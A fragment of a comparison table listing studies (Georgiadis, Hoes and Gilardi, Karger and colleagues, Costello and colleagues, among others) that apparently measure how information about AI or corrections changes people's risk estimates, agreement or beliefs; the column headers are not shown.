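| Georgiadis | No | Yes | No | No | One condition | Probability |
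| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes, as headlines | No, only headlines about benefits | No | Yes | Ratings |
| Hou and colleagues | Neutral texts about AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Agreement |
| Field | Article about AI misuse | Yes | No | No | Yes | Agreement |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | No | No | Yes, with replies | One condition | Probability ranges |
| Karger and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, with replies | One condition | Probability |
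| Costello and colleagues | No | Yes, until the correction | Yes | Yes, as a correction | For the first conversation only | Belief in a conspiracy theory |
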